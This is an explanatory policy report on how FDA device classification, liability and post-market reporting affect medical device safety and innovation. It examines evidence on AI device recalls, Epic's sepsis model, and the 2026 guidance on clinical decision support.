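After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings rose by about 140% and FDA submissions by about 315%. Submissions jumped at once, while patents climbed over several years. Rogers suggests that some firms had finished products, either unreleased or already on sale in Europe, that had not been worth the cost of full approval, while new inventions took longer.

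The number of firms submitting their first device of any kind rose by 600%, but the base was low, and the increase was from about one such firm every 14 years to about one every two years. Submissions rose most among firms with the least experience of FDA review, by around 850%, compared with about 50% among the most experienced. If approval costs were minor, it would be hard to explain why they had held back inexperienced firms so much more.

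Rogers matched patents to devices by keyword, which also picks up patents on related drugs and other technologies. When a language model screened out patents that didn't describe a device, the increase in patent filings shrank by about a third in absolute terms, but filings still more than doubled.

Ending review altogether, by moving devices from Class II to Class I, had smaller effects. The increase in patents isn't statistically significant with matched controls, although first-time patenting firms increased by 72%. Prices of procedures that used these devices fell by roughly 30% when a language model matched devices to procedures, and by about half that when human coders did. The 2023 version of Rogers's paper reported a price fall of about 35% after moves from Class III to Class II, but the 2025 version reports none.

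### What happened to safety

Rogers found no statistically significant rise in serious adverse events overall after devices moved from Class III to Class II. This is much weaker than a finding that safety stayed the same. Reported hospitalisations rose significantly relative to matched controls, and most of the alternative statistical methods in the paper's appendix produce the same result. Comparisons with the other two control groups show increases of nearly the same size, with wider margins of error. In the cost-benefit calculation, Rogers allows for about one extra death a year per device type, with a confidence interval from slightly fewer deaths to 2.4 more.

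Reported harm can rise without the devices becoming more dangerous. Four times as many new products reached the FDA, so doctors probably used these devices more, which would raise the first term in the formula. Dividing the harm by the number of uses would show whether each use had become riskier, but Rogers could link only three of the twelve device types to procedures in the insurance data.

After devices moved from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than expected from the control groups. Deaths also fell, though that estimate is less certain. Rogers could link 15 of these device types to procedure counts, and for those, serious events per procedure also fell. From about seven years after the change, reclassified devices had roughly half as many recalls a year as the matched controls. The chance that at least one patent in a given device type and year mentioned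 safety roughly doubled, from about 5%.

So devices apparently became safer after the government stopped checking them. Rogers's explanation is that their makers became easier to sue.

### The legal defence that came with review

The 1976 law that created the device classes overrides, or preempts, state requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. The Supreme Court relied on that law in *Riegel*, an eight-to-one ruling that shields devices with premarket approval from many injury lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* lists the affected claims, including negligent design, testing, manufacturing and labelling. Patients can still sue a maker for breaking FDA requirements.

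Class II devices have had less stable protection from lawsuits. In the early 1990s, many courts also treated 510(k) clearance as a defence. The Supreme Court weakened that protection in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996, and today it mostly covers Class II devices for which the FDA has set specific requirements. Even so, Rogers found cases in which clearance had barred claims over products as ordinary as latex gloves and tampons. Class I devices have no comparable protection, so a maker whose device moved from Class II to Class I could lose a defence.

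An invented example shows how this might improve safety. Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on a safer hinge for a hospital bed, preventing injuries that would lead to $3 million in damages. If clearance protects the firm from lawsuits and buyers can't judge how safe a hinge is, the firm gains nothing from spending more than the FDA requires. Without that protection, it saves $2 million by fitting the safer hinge. But a firm worth only $500,000 can't lose more than that, so it may keep the old hinge and risk bankruptcy. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof".

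If this is right, large firms should have improved safety more than small ones, and Rogers found that they did. Among large listed firms, the probability of at least one safety-related invention rose by more than 150% after review ended. Smaller firms responded less, and their serious adverse events fell less. This evidence is suggestive at best, because firm size is correlated with many other things, such as the number of engineers a firm employs.

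A better test came in 2015, when the FDA ended 510(k) review for more than 200 further Class II device types, most of which already had no special protection from liability. Serious adverse events and recalls did not change significantly, while the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. Ending review without changing liability seems to have brought in competitors without detectably affecting safety. This fits Rogers's explanation, but the data are noisy enough that a modest change in either direction could go undetected.

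The timing of the earlier episode fits the theory poorly. *Lohr* weakened the defence for Class II devices in general in 1996, the year of the first batch of reclassifications and two years before the second. Devices that stayed in Class II lost much of their protection too, including the control group that wasn't reclassified until 2019. Rogers found falls in hospitalisations and life-threatening events relative to that group as well, and a difference in legal exposure can't easily explain them.

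### Fiedler's objection to the safety data

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, the economist Fiedler raised a more basic problem with an earlier version of the study. The FDA's database of device problems began including hospitals' reports in 1991, distributors' and voluntary reports in 1993, and manufacturers' reports in 1996. The last and largest expansion came just as the FDA was moving devices from Class II to Class I.

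The size of the estimates shows why this matters. Before the change, a typical affected device type had 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, but the estimated fall is 1.8 a year, more than twelve times that number. The estimated fall can exceed the starting count only because reports about the control devices rose sharply once manufacturers' reports entered the database, and Rogers assumes that reports about the reclassified devices would have risen by the same amount. Fiedler argues that differences between the groups when reporting was sparse may be a poor guide to what would have happened under full reporting. The similar earlier trends are weak evidence for Rogers's assumption, since almost any two series look alike when both are close to zero.

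Rogers has since added several checks. Reports from people other than manufacturers, which had no such jump in 1996, also fell for the reclassified devices. Large falls still appear when the methods compare percentage changes, which cancels out any rise in reporting that multiplies both groups' counts equally. Recalls are harder to hide than injuries, and the 2015 change shows that ending review doesn't automatically reduce reporting.

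These checks make it unlikely that the database accounts for the whole improvement. But manufacturers' reports may still matter more for some kinds of device than for others, and the recall data start only in 2000, after the changes. The data on the rise in firms and products after Class III moves are much firmer. Fiedler accepts that a device's class can strongly affect patenting and entry, but considers the overall effect on welfare unclear.

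### Old devices and new software

The FDA doesn't choose devices for reclassification at random. For the 1996 changes, it used a score based partly on deaths and injuries, and for the 1998 changes, it considered only device types with no recently reported deaths. The results therefore describe devices that officials already thought fairly safe. Fiedler doubts that the results for Class III apply to other Class III devices, which have very different profiles. For the moves to Class I, he asks why the FDA had originally put the reclassified and matched devices in different classes if they were really alike.

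The age of the device types is a bigger obstacle to applying the findings to AI. None of the twelve types that left Class III is AI software, and the Class I group is largely things like beds, water-filled heat packs and laboratory tests. Rogers found that newer types tended to become riskier after moving down a class, while older ones tended to become safer. The estimated crossover came about 30 years after a type first appeared for moves from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I.

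Neither threshold is precise. The 30-year figure comes from only 25 device types, and Rogers relied on a language model for many of the introduction dates. But the reasoning behind the thresholds is sensible. Once engineers and regulators know how a product fails, they can write a standard for it, and individual review adds less. An AI tool that reads scans may reach the market because it resembles a device from the 1990s, even though it fails in new ways. The study gives little reason to expect that dropping review for such tools would make them safer, and more reason to expect that many small developers would enter the market.

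### What lawsuits do to new devices

If liability is to replace part of device review, it matters whether lawsuits improve products or just deter firms from developing them. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020, during which 16 of them faced 37 mass lawsuits. During a lawsuit, which typically lasted about seven years, the targeted firms were about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the same product category. Competitors also submitted fewer new devices in that category, but the drop was smaller.

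The damage was narrower than business groups often warn. Submissions didn't fall in other categories, even those with closely related technology, and patenting continued at its usual rate. New products returned soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during or after litigation had fewer and less severe adverse events than earlier ones, so the lawsuits seem to have changed what firms built as well as how quickly.

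Review rules also affected how often people sued. After *Riegel*, litigation over devices with premarket approval dropped. Galasso and Luo also used an unusual FDA reporting practice. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency put some adverse event reports, covering about 100 product categories, in a separate database that it never made public. Whether reports were public had a significant effect on the likelihood of a lawsuit. Liability therefore depends on detection and reporting, as a regulator's own statistics do, because a court can do little about a pattern of failures that lawyers can't find.

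Protection from lawsuits may also change which products firms develop. Gentry and McMichael, in *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020), found that after *Riegel*, approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones. A firm that can no longer be sued over a risky device has more reason to make one. Approval counts don't show whether this helps or harms patients, because lawsuits could have been keeping out either valuable treatments or bad ones.

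Liability can do the most harm to innovation when it falls on a supplier. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden rise in legal risk for suppliers of polymers used in medical implants. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Large suppliers withdrew from the market because the risk far outweighed their modest profits from implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers' own polymer patenting didn't. A company that sells a diagnostic tool built on another firm's AI model depends on that firm in much the same way.

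### The cost of delay and the value of testing

Strict review takes time, especially for the first firm to bring a new kind of device to market. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern examined three decades of approvals and found that these pioneers spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in the approval process than the firms that followed them. Stern estimates that such a delay costs upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market, so a firm may do better to let a competitor go first. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so the extra wait doesn't simply reflect harder science.

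Testing requirements delay new devices, but they also produce information about them. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured both effects by comparing coronary stents in the United States and the European Union from 2004 to 2013. These stents are small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. Both systems required evidence that a stent was safe, but only the FDA also required evidence that it was effective, which usually meant a large clinical trial.

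European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in the United States, and they got the stents that reached both markets ten months earlier. But they knew less about the stents they could choose from. Researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe, with an average of 280 patients. For stents with FDA approval, the figures were 85% and 1,313 patients.

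To find out whether doctors valued the extra evidence from American trials, Grennan and Town compared stents already on sale in Europe that were going through those trials with stents that weren't. Use of the trial stents grew and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. The other stents showed neither pattern. Both groups started with similar uncertainty about quality, so the difference probably isn't because doctors had less to learn about the others.

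Grennan and Town then built an economic model to weigh that information against the cost and delay. In the model, American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best possible policy. Europe would have gained from trials at least 16 months longer than its rules required, and it was already benefiting from evidence that American rules forced firms to produce.

Rogers's study and this one cover different products, so their conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Stents were high-risk devices, new models kept arriving, and their quality varied a lot. The devices in Rogers's study were mostly old and well understood. Grennan and Town can't say what would happen without any safety review, because both markets had some, and in a post for LSE they urge care in applying the stent results elsewhere. New AI tools are probably closer to stents than to hospital beds in how little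 buyers know about them.

The stent study also bears on the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. In the study's model, total welfare would rise by 15% to 18% if monitoring taught doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost. But Grennan and Town found that, in practice, European doctors learned almost nothing about stents from routine use. Nobody was systematically recording which stent each patient received and how that patient fared.

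## Which AI failures do medical device approval and reporting catch?

The HeartFlow case from January 2019 shows how hard it is to tell from the FDA's records what an AI tool got wrong. After the patient had chest pain, a second scan showed that the first result had been a false negative, and the patient urgently needed cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow reported an injury to the FDA, then investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software. Babic and colleagues conclude that "injury" was the wrong label because the device hadn't caused the harm. That's debatable, because when a hospital buys an analysis that depends on both a program and an analyst, it matters little to the patient which of them failed.

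That report exists only because the patient got worse, a second scan exposed the error, and somebody told the company. Many AI errors go unreported because at least one of these steps doesn't happen.

### From clearance to recall

At clearance, FDA reviewers rely on what the maker submits, so they can catch a tool that does badly in the maker's own tests or differs too much from its predicate, the already marketed device it is compared with. But they can't tell how well the tool will work in a hospital whose patients, scanners or staff differ from those in the tests.

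Hospitals report deaths and serious injuries, and they also send the FDA a yearly summary. They can report errors that staff caught in time, but they gain little by doing so.

The manufacturer sees more because it receives complaints from all its customers, though it may not learn of problems that nobody complains about. The FDA's rules define a complaint as any allegation that a device falls short in quality, reliability, safety or performance, among other things. The manufacturer must evaluate each complaint and decide whether it has to report the event.

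The FDA receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices of all kinds. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, these reports alone can't show how often a problem occurs or what caused it. People under-report problems, some reports are inaccurate, and the agency doesn't know how often each device is used. The FDA therefore has only one term in the earlier formula, the number of recorded failures.

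The last step is a recall. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as removing or correcting a product that violates the laws the agency enforces. A software fix can therefore count as a recall even if hospitals keep using the device. The federal rule on *Reports of corrections and removals* requires manufacturers to tell the FDA within ten working days of starting a correction or removal meant to reduce a health risk.

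Manufacturers make nearly all recall decisions themselves. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that manufacturers recalled 3,934 devices in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all voluntarily. The FDA can order a recall but has done so only four times, most recently in 1992, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The recall record therefore mostly covers faults that manufacturers noticed and chose to fix.

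### Three counts of AI recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share reported for 510(k) devices in general.

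The 43% figure can mislead because many of the devices were new, leaving little time for a late recall, and a single device could contribute many events. The researchers' survival analysis avoids both problems by following each device to its first recall and accounting for its time on the market. In that analysis, an estimated 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk was still highest in the first year, at about twice the yearly rate of the next two.

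Two other studies used earlier versions of the FDA's list and got different totals: *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
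|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices examined | 950 | 878 | 903 |
| Latest devices included | November 2024 | March 2024 | August 2024 |
| What they counted | Each pairing of a recall with a device | Recall events | Devices with a recall |
| Total | 182 (60 devices) | 162 | 43 |

The counts differ mostly because the studies used different units. Recalled devices in the first study had three events each on average. The gap between 60 and 43 devices is harder to explain, since three more months and 47 more devices probably wouldn't add 17 recalled ones. Much of the gap may come from how each team matched recalls to products. Chen and colleagues note that AI devices have no code of their own in the FDA's data.

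None of these totals is a count of AI failures. The FDA's list includes whole scanners and laboratory machines that contain some AI, and 27 of the 182 events involved physical or biochemical hazards. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of devices combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

Software problems were still common. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 events. Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers named software design as the root cause of 42% of AI device recalls, compared with 7% for 510(k) devices in general. In another 23%, the manufacturer was still investigating the cause.

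### Did tested devices have fewer recalls?

Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study (13 recalled devices), 7.8% of devices without one (17), and 7.2% of devices for which public documents didn't show whether there was one (13). These apparently large differences are based on few recalls.

The gap shrinks once the researchers allow for other differences between devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimate that the chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't. The plausible ranges, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, overlap almost completely. Devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a range from 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues call this an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that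 the true ratio exceeds one, rather than the usual 95%.

With more than 30 candidate variables and only 43 recalled devices, no model could separate the causes well. To avoid spurious findings, the researchers used a method that pulls weak effects towards zero, which may also have shrunk a real effect. They also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after each device went on sale. If poor testing leads to faults, and faults lead to reports and then recalls, holding the reports constant removes part of the effect of poor testing on recalls.

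Lee, Kramer and colleagues found a stronger link. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. But they didn't adjust for hardware, which mattered more than any other factor in Ren's model. They also relied on public FDA summaries, so a company that ran a study without publishing it would count as having none.

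The evidence makes it likely that untested devices have more problems, but nobody knows how many of them a study would have prevented, because a company careful enough to run a trial is probably careful in other ways too.

### What a recall says about a device

Suppose two companies sell tools that miss small brain bleeds because of the same flaw. One checks its tool's results every month, finds the flaw and corrects it, which puts a recall on its record. The other collects no results and has no recall on its record, although patients are safer with the first company's tool.

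In Ren's study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching problem report in the FDA's database and no safety notice in the 18 European countries searched. Something else presumably prompted those recalls, perhaps the manufacturers' own testing, although the search by name could have missed some reports.

Company size may similarly affect whether faults are noticed and reported. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues but had 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The difference may also arise because large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault, and employ more staff to handle complaints. The study didn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device.

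A recall can also stay open when the faulty product is no longer in use. In the same study, 108 of the 182 events remained unresolved, but the GAO found that the FDA lacked the staff to meet its three-month goal for closing recalls, so some of these may have been waiting for paperwork.

Companies can also fix software without a recall. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received new software versions, but it doesn't say how many of those updates fixed errors. A manufacturer generally doesn't have to report an update as a correction if it regards the update as an improvement rather than a response to a health risk.

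### What the adverse event reports contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports in the FDA's device database from 2010 to 2023 connected with 823 cleared AI devices. The great majority of those devices had no reports.

According to the researchers, fewer than five AI devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product type doesn't support a figure that high, because the four largest types account for 776 reports, or 82%. The reports are still highly concentrated, since two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and the Dario blood glucose monitor, together account for 594 of them.

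These two were not necessarily the most dangerous AI devices in America. Their makers may report more diligently, and a glucose monitor has many users who test themselves often and can notice an odd reading. Some of the Dario reports described mistakes by users, including one who used an expired cartridge of test strips. The database held only two reports about a remote patient-monitoring system, but in both the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people, which could kill someone if it happened again.

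Much of the basic information was missing from the reports:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

When a report omits the location, a researcher can't tell whether a tool fails mainly in one hospital or with one kind of patient. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more, but the customer didn't reply.

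The labels can mislead too. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions, and only two described deaths. In both cases, a relative told Dario that a customer had died but didn't blame the monitor. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new reporting system would replace the device database in May, but the new system can't fill in details missing from the reports.

### Failures that aren't malfunctions

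The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure to perform as intended. This definition works better for a pump that stops than for a program that gives probabilities.

Babic and colleagues show that some failures exist only at the level of a group, while the reporting system collects events one patient at a time. In their example, a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the program gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it's badly wrong.

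Drift is a failure of this kind. A tool learns from past patients, and its answers get worse when the patients change or the relationship between their symptoms and the disease changes, even though the software itself has not changed since it was cleared. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a model used across the Veterans Health Administration, the public health system for former soldiers, whose alarms became less reliable over time. A doctor there would have seen some false alarms from the start and a few more later, with no single event to report.

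Uneven performance is just as hard to see from a single case. A tool could find 95% of cancers in a group that makes up nine-tenths of patients with the disease, and 70% in everyone else. Its overall rate would be 92.5%, which sounds excellent, and each missed cancer in the smaller group would look like the ordinary misses that every test has. Someone would have to compare the groups to find the pattern, and no rule about reporting individual events requires that.

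Clinicians also correct many errors without telling anyone. If a triage tool gives poor advice, doctors may learn to ignore it. They then have no injury to report, and the manufacturer may never hear that its product is useless. The same review cites a set of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses.

A study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya provides rare data on such corrections. The clinics used a language model to advise clinicians, and reviewers later judged its advice to be actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. The harmful advice ended up in the final notes for 67 of those visits but not for the other 48, presumably because the clinician had rejected it. Injury reports would reveal none of those 48 cases and perhaps few of the 67, since bad advice in the notes doesn't always hurt the patient. Sebin and Karaman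 Sebin report that a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the model didn't need FDA review, and nobody had to report its failures to a central body. The next section explains how software can fall outside device law.

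Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the model, checked its scores against what had happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported the results, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
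|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of those it flagged had the condition. Doctors needed the most help with patients who had sepsis but didn't get antibiotics in time, and the model identified just 183 of those patients.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Michigan, the area under the curve was 0.63.

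Much of the gap came from how Epic defined success. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Because the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, it could score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, which doesn't help those doctors. The Michigan team counted only scores from before treatment began. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

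No individual report would have exposed this. The software ran as designed, and a doctor whose patient developed sepsis without an alert would have seen a model that sometimes misses cases, as they all do. It took a hospital with the data, the statisticians and the freedom to publish. (A later section covers whether hospitals can do such testing routinely.)

The model performed poorly outside Michigan too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an average area under the curve of 0.65, with wide variation between hospitals. The model also appears to have drifted. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news site STAT, which found that the model's predictions got significantly worse as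 the pandemic changed who was in hospital.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses the current international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. The AI Incident Database records a spokesperson saying that this definition didn't exist when the company developed the first model.

The updated sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84. But when the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the new model flagged didn't have sepsis. The threshold needed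 to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results.

Criticism by outside researchers thus led to a better product without a regulator's involvement. But the new version was slow to reach patients, and Epic did not have to recall the original. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

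### Clinical studies first, or better monitoring afterwards?

Epic's first model is a good argument for testing before sale. It performed poorly from the start, at least by the Michigan team's definition of sepsis, and an independent trial in a few hospitals would probably have shown this before hundreds of others bought it. Ordinary 510(k) clearance might have missed the problem, because a reviewer could have accepted Epic's own figures without asking how the company had decided who had sepsis.

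In 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis warning system from Bayesian Health, a rival to Epic that grew out of Johns Hopkins University. Its chief executive, Suchi Saria, told MedCity News (2026) that the company spent years working with the agency on a reliable definition of sepsis, tests in varied hospitals, the risks of missed cases and too many alerts, and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. FDA reviewers seem to have asked about these points, which are largely the ones on which Epic's first model had failed.

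The evidence that the rival tool helps patients is promising but not conclusive. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a study of more than 764,000 patient visits at five hospitals, in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die if clinicians acted on the alerts. But doctors may have responded faster to patients who were easier to save. The study also predates clearance by four years, so it can't show that FDA review made the tool better.

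Lee, Kramer and colleagues want the FDA to require a test on patients before sale, or to issue clearances that lapse unless the company later supplies evidence. Tinglong Dai, the study's senior researcher, suggested to MedTech Dive that the agency could revoke a clearance after five years if a device had no public clinical data and no proof that it worked in practice. The early recalls support requiring such evidence, as does the finding that European doctors learned almost nothing about stents from routine use. But expensive approval kept small companies out of the device market in Rogers's study, and a trial in three hospitals provides little evidence of how a device will perform in a fourth with different patients.

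Monitoring is better suited to catching drift and differences between hospitals or patient groups. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a tool's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. The reports would also cover how the tool performs in different groups and whether similar patients get similar answers. This would fill the biggest gap in the present system by requiring someone to look at results for whole groups of patients. However, manufacturers would be judging their own products, using data that belong mostly to hospitals.

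A tool's accuracy is harder to measure once it is in use, because the tool changes the outcomes used to judge it. A sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and researchers often use those same orders to decide who had sepsis. As Wong, Currey and colleagues point out, the model can then look more accurate than it is. It can also look less accurate than it is if early treatment prevents the organ damage that would have confirmed the alert. A study before launch avoids this by running the model without showing doctors its output and comparing its scores with what they do.

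Trials and monitoring can't replace each other. A trial can't show how a tool will perform once the patients it is used on change, and monitoring reveals that a tool never worked only after doctors have relied on it. Clearances that expire would combine the two, but the FDA would need staff to examine the evidence. It lists more than 1,600 AI authorisations, so a five-year limit would mean over 300 renewals a year, and the agency already struggles to close its recalls on time.

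## How does the legal definition of a medical device change what developers build?

Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review, while Bayesian Health spent years answering the agency's questions about its rival tool. Developers have a strong reason to build software that falls outside the legal definition of a device, because such software needs no clearance. Whether a program falls outside that definition depends largely on what data it reads, what it displays and who uses it.

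### Four conditions for exemption

Congress created the exemption for clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Covington, a law firm, lists four conditions that software must meet to escape device regulation:

- It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns and signals from sensors such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
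- It gives its advice to a health professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis for the advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

These conditions concern what the maker intends the software to do, and the FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets them. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), came out in January. Guidance doesn't have the force of law, but a company that ignores it risks a warning letter.

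### A blood pressure program on both sides of the line

Suppose a company sells a program that helps family doctors choose a drug for high blood pressure. The program reads the patient's age, other illnesses, current prescriptions and the blood pressure readings from recent appointments, then lists the drugs that national guidelines recommend and gives the reason for each. This version should be exempt, but small changes could alter its status.

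| Change to the program | Likely status since January 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a continuous trace from a wearable sensor | Device | A stream of measurements counts as a pattern, unlike occasional readings |
| Reads a photograph of the patient's retina | Device | This is a medical image |
| Names one drug, because only one is suitable | Device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules | The FDA tolerates a single recommendation in this case |
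| Estimates the long-term risk of a heart attack | Device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules | The FDA tolerates some risk scores based on accepted measures |
| Warns of a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Device | The doctor has too little time to check |
| Gives no reasons | Device | The doctor has nothing to check |
| Advises patients directly | Outside the exemption | The exemption covers only advice to professionals |

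The heart attack rows follow an FDA example discussed in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The agency won't enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a common blood test. It would enforce them if the software also used genetic variants with no established relevance, or if it predicted an event within 24 hours. The FDA hasn't explained where the cutoff falls between a day and a lifetime, so the developer of a 30-day warning has to guess whether the agency would enforce the rules.

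Whether a program legally counts as a medical device doesn't always depend on its risk to patients. Adding a retina photograph to a blood pressure program might make it more accurate, but would also bring it under FDA review. Some developers have probably left out useful inputs for this reason, although this is hard to document because the features were never built.

### What changed in January 2026

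The FDA's previous guidance dated from September 2022. The table compares how the agency handled the most disputed points.

| Issue | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Device | No enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Device | No enforcement for some scores |
| Urgent decisions | Device | Still a device, mainly because the professional can't check the advice in time |
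| Medical information | What clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also other information whose relevance accepted sources support |
| Explaining the advice | Detailed disclosure | A summary, with the most important details first |

The change on single recommendations matters most for design. According to Covington, developers who followed the 2022 text seemed to have to list multiple options in every situation, even when only one made clinical sense. In the invented program, that could mean listing a second drug that the patient's kidneys can't tolerate, which the doctor would be better off not seeing.

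The FDA hasn't changed its view of the law. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that software with a single recommendation still fails the exemption, and the agency has only chosen not to regulate it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's commentary, says such software can be "non-device". That makes the developer's position sound safer than it is, because the FDA could start regulating the software without a new law from Congress. The agency also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", so a developer must decide what to do when guidelines conflict.

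The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but the text doesn't discuss AI. It also leaves out consumer chatbots, which a later section of this report covers. Covington noted that the FDA planned to revise its separate policy on mobile medical apps in fiscal year 2026, which might clarify the rules for symptom checkers.

It's hard to tell whether products have changed since January. Exempt software doesn't appear on the FDA's list of AI devices, so there is no public record when a company stops padding its list of options. Language models also improved a lot in 2026, so hospitals would have got different tools anyway. A researcher with old and new versions of many products could use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of the FDA's change from that of better models. Tools for urgent decisions would make a reasonable comparison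 group, because the FDA treats them much as it did before.

The rule on urgency also affects sepsis software. Under both versions of the guidance, an alert that calls for immediate treatment is a device. Epic's first sepsis model was in hospitals years before the FDA published the 2022 version.

### Features that the rules shape

The clearest documented case of a rule determining a product's features is in radiology. In 2018 the FDA authorised software from Viz.ai that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans and alerts a specialist. The authorisation created a category for triage software, which by regulation excludes any program that marks a suspicious spot on the original image or removes a scan from the radiologist's queue. A triage program that finds a likely blockage can therefore prompt a doctor to look at the scan soon but can't show where the blockage is.

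Triage software is also easier to test, because its maker can usually run it on stored scans and measure how often it is right. Software that helps radiologists find or diagnose disease generally needs a study in which radiologists read scans with and without it. Developers thus have a reason to sell a model for triage even if it could do more, though outsiders can rarely prove that this was the motive.

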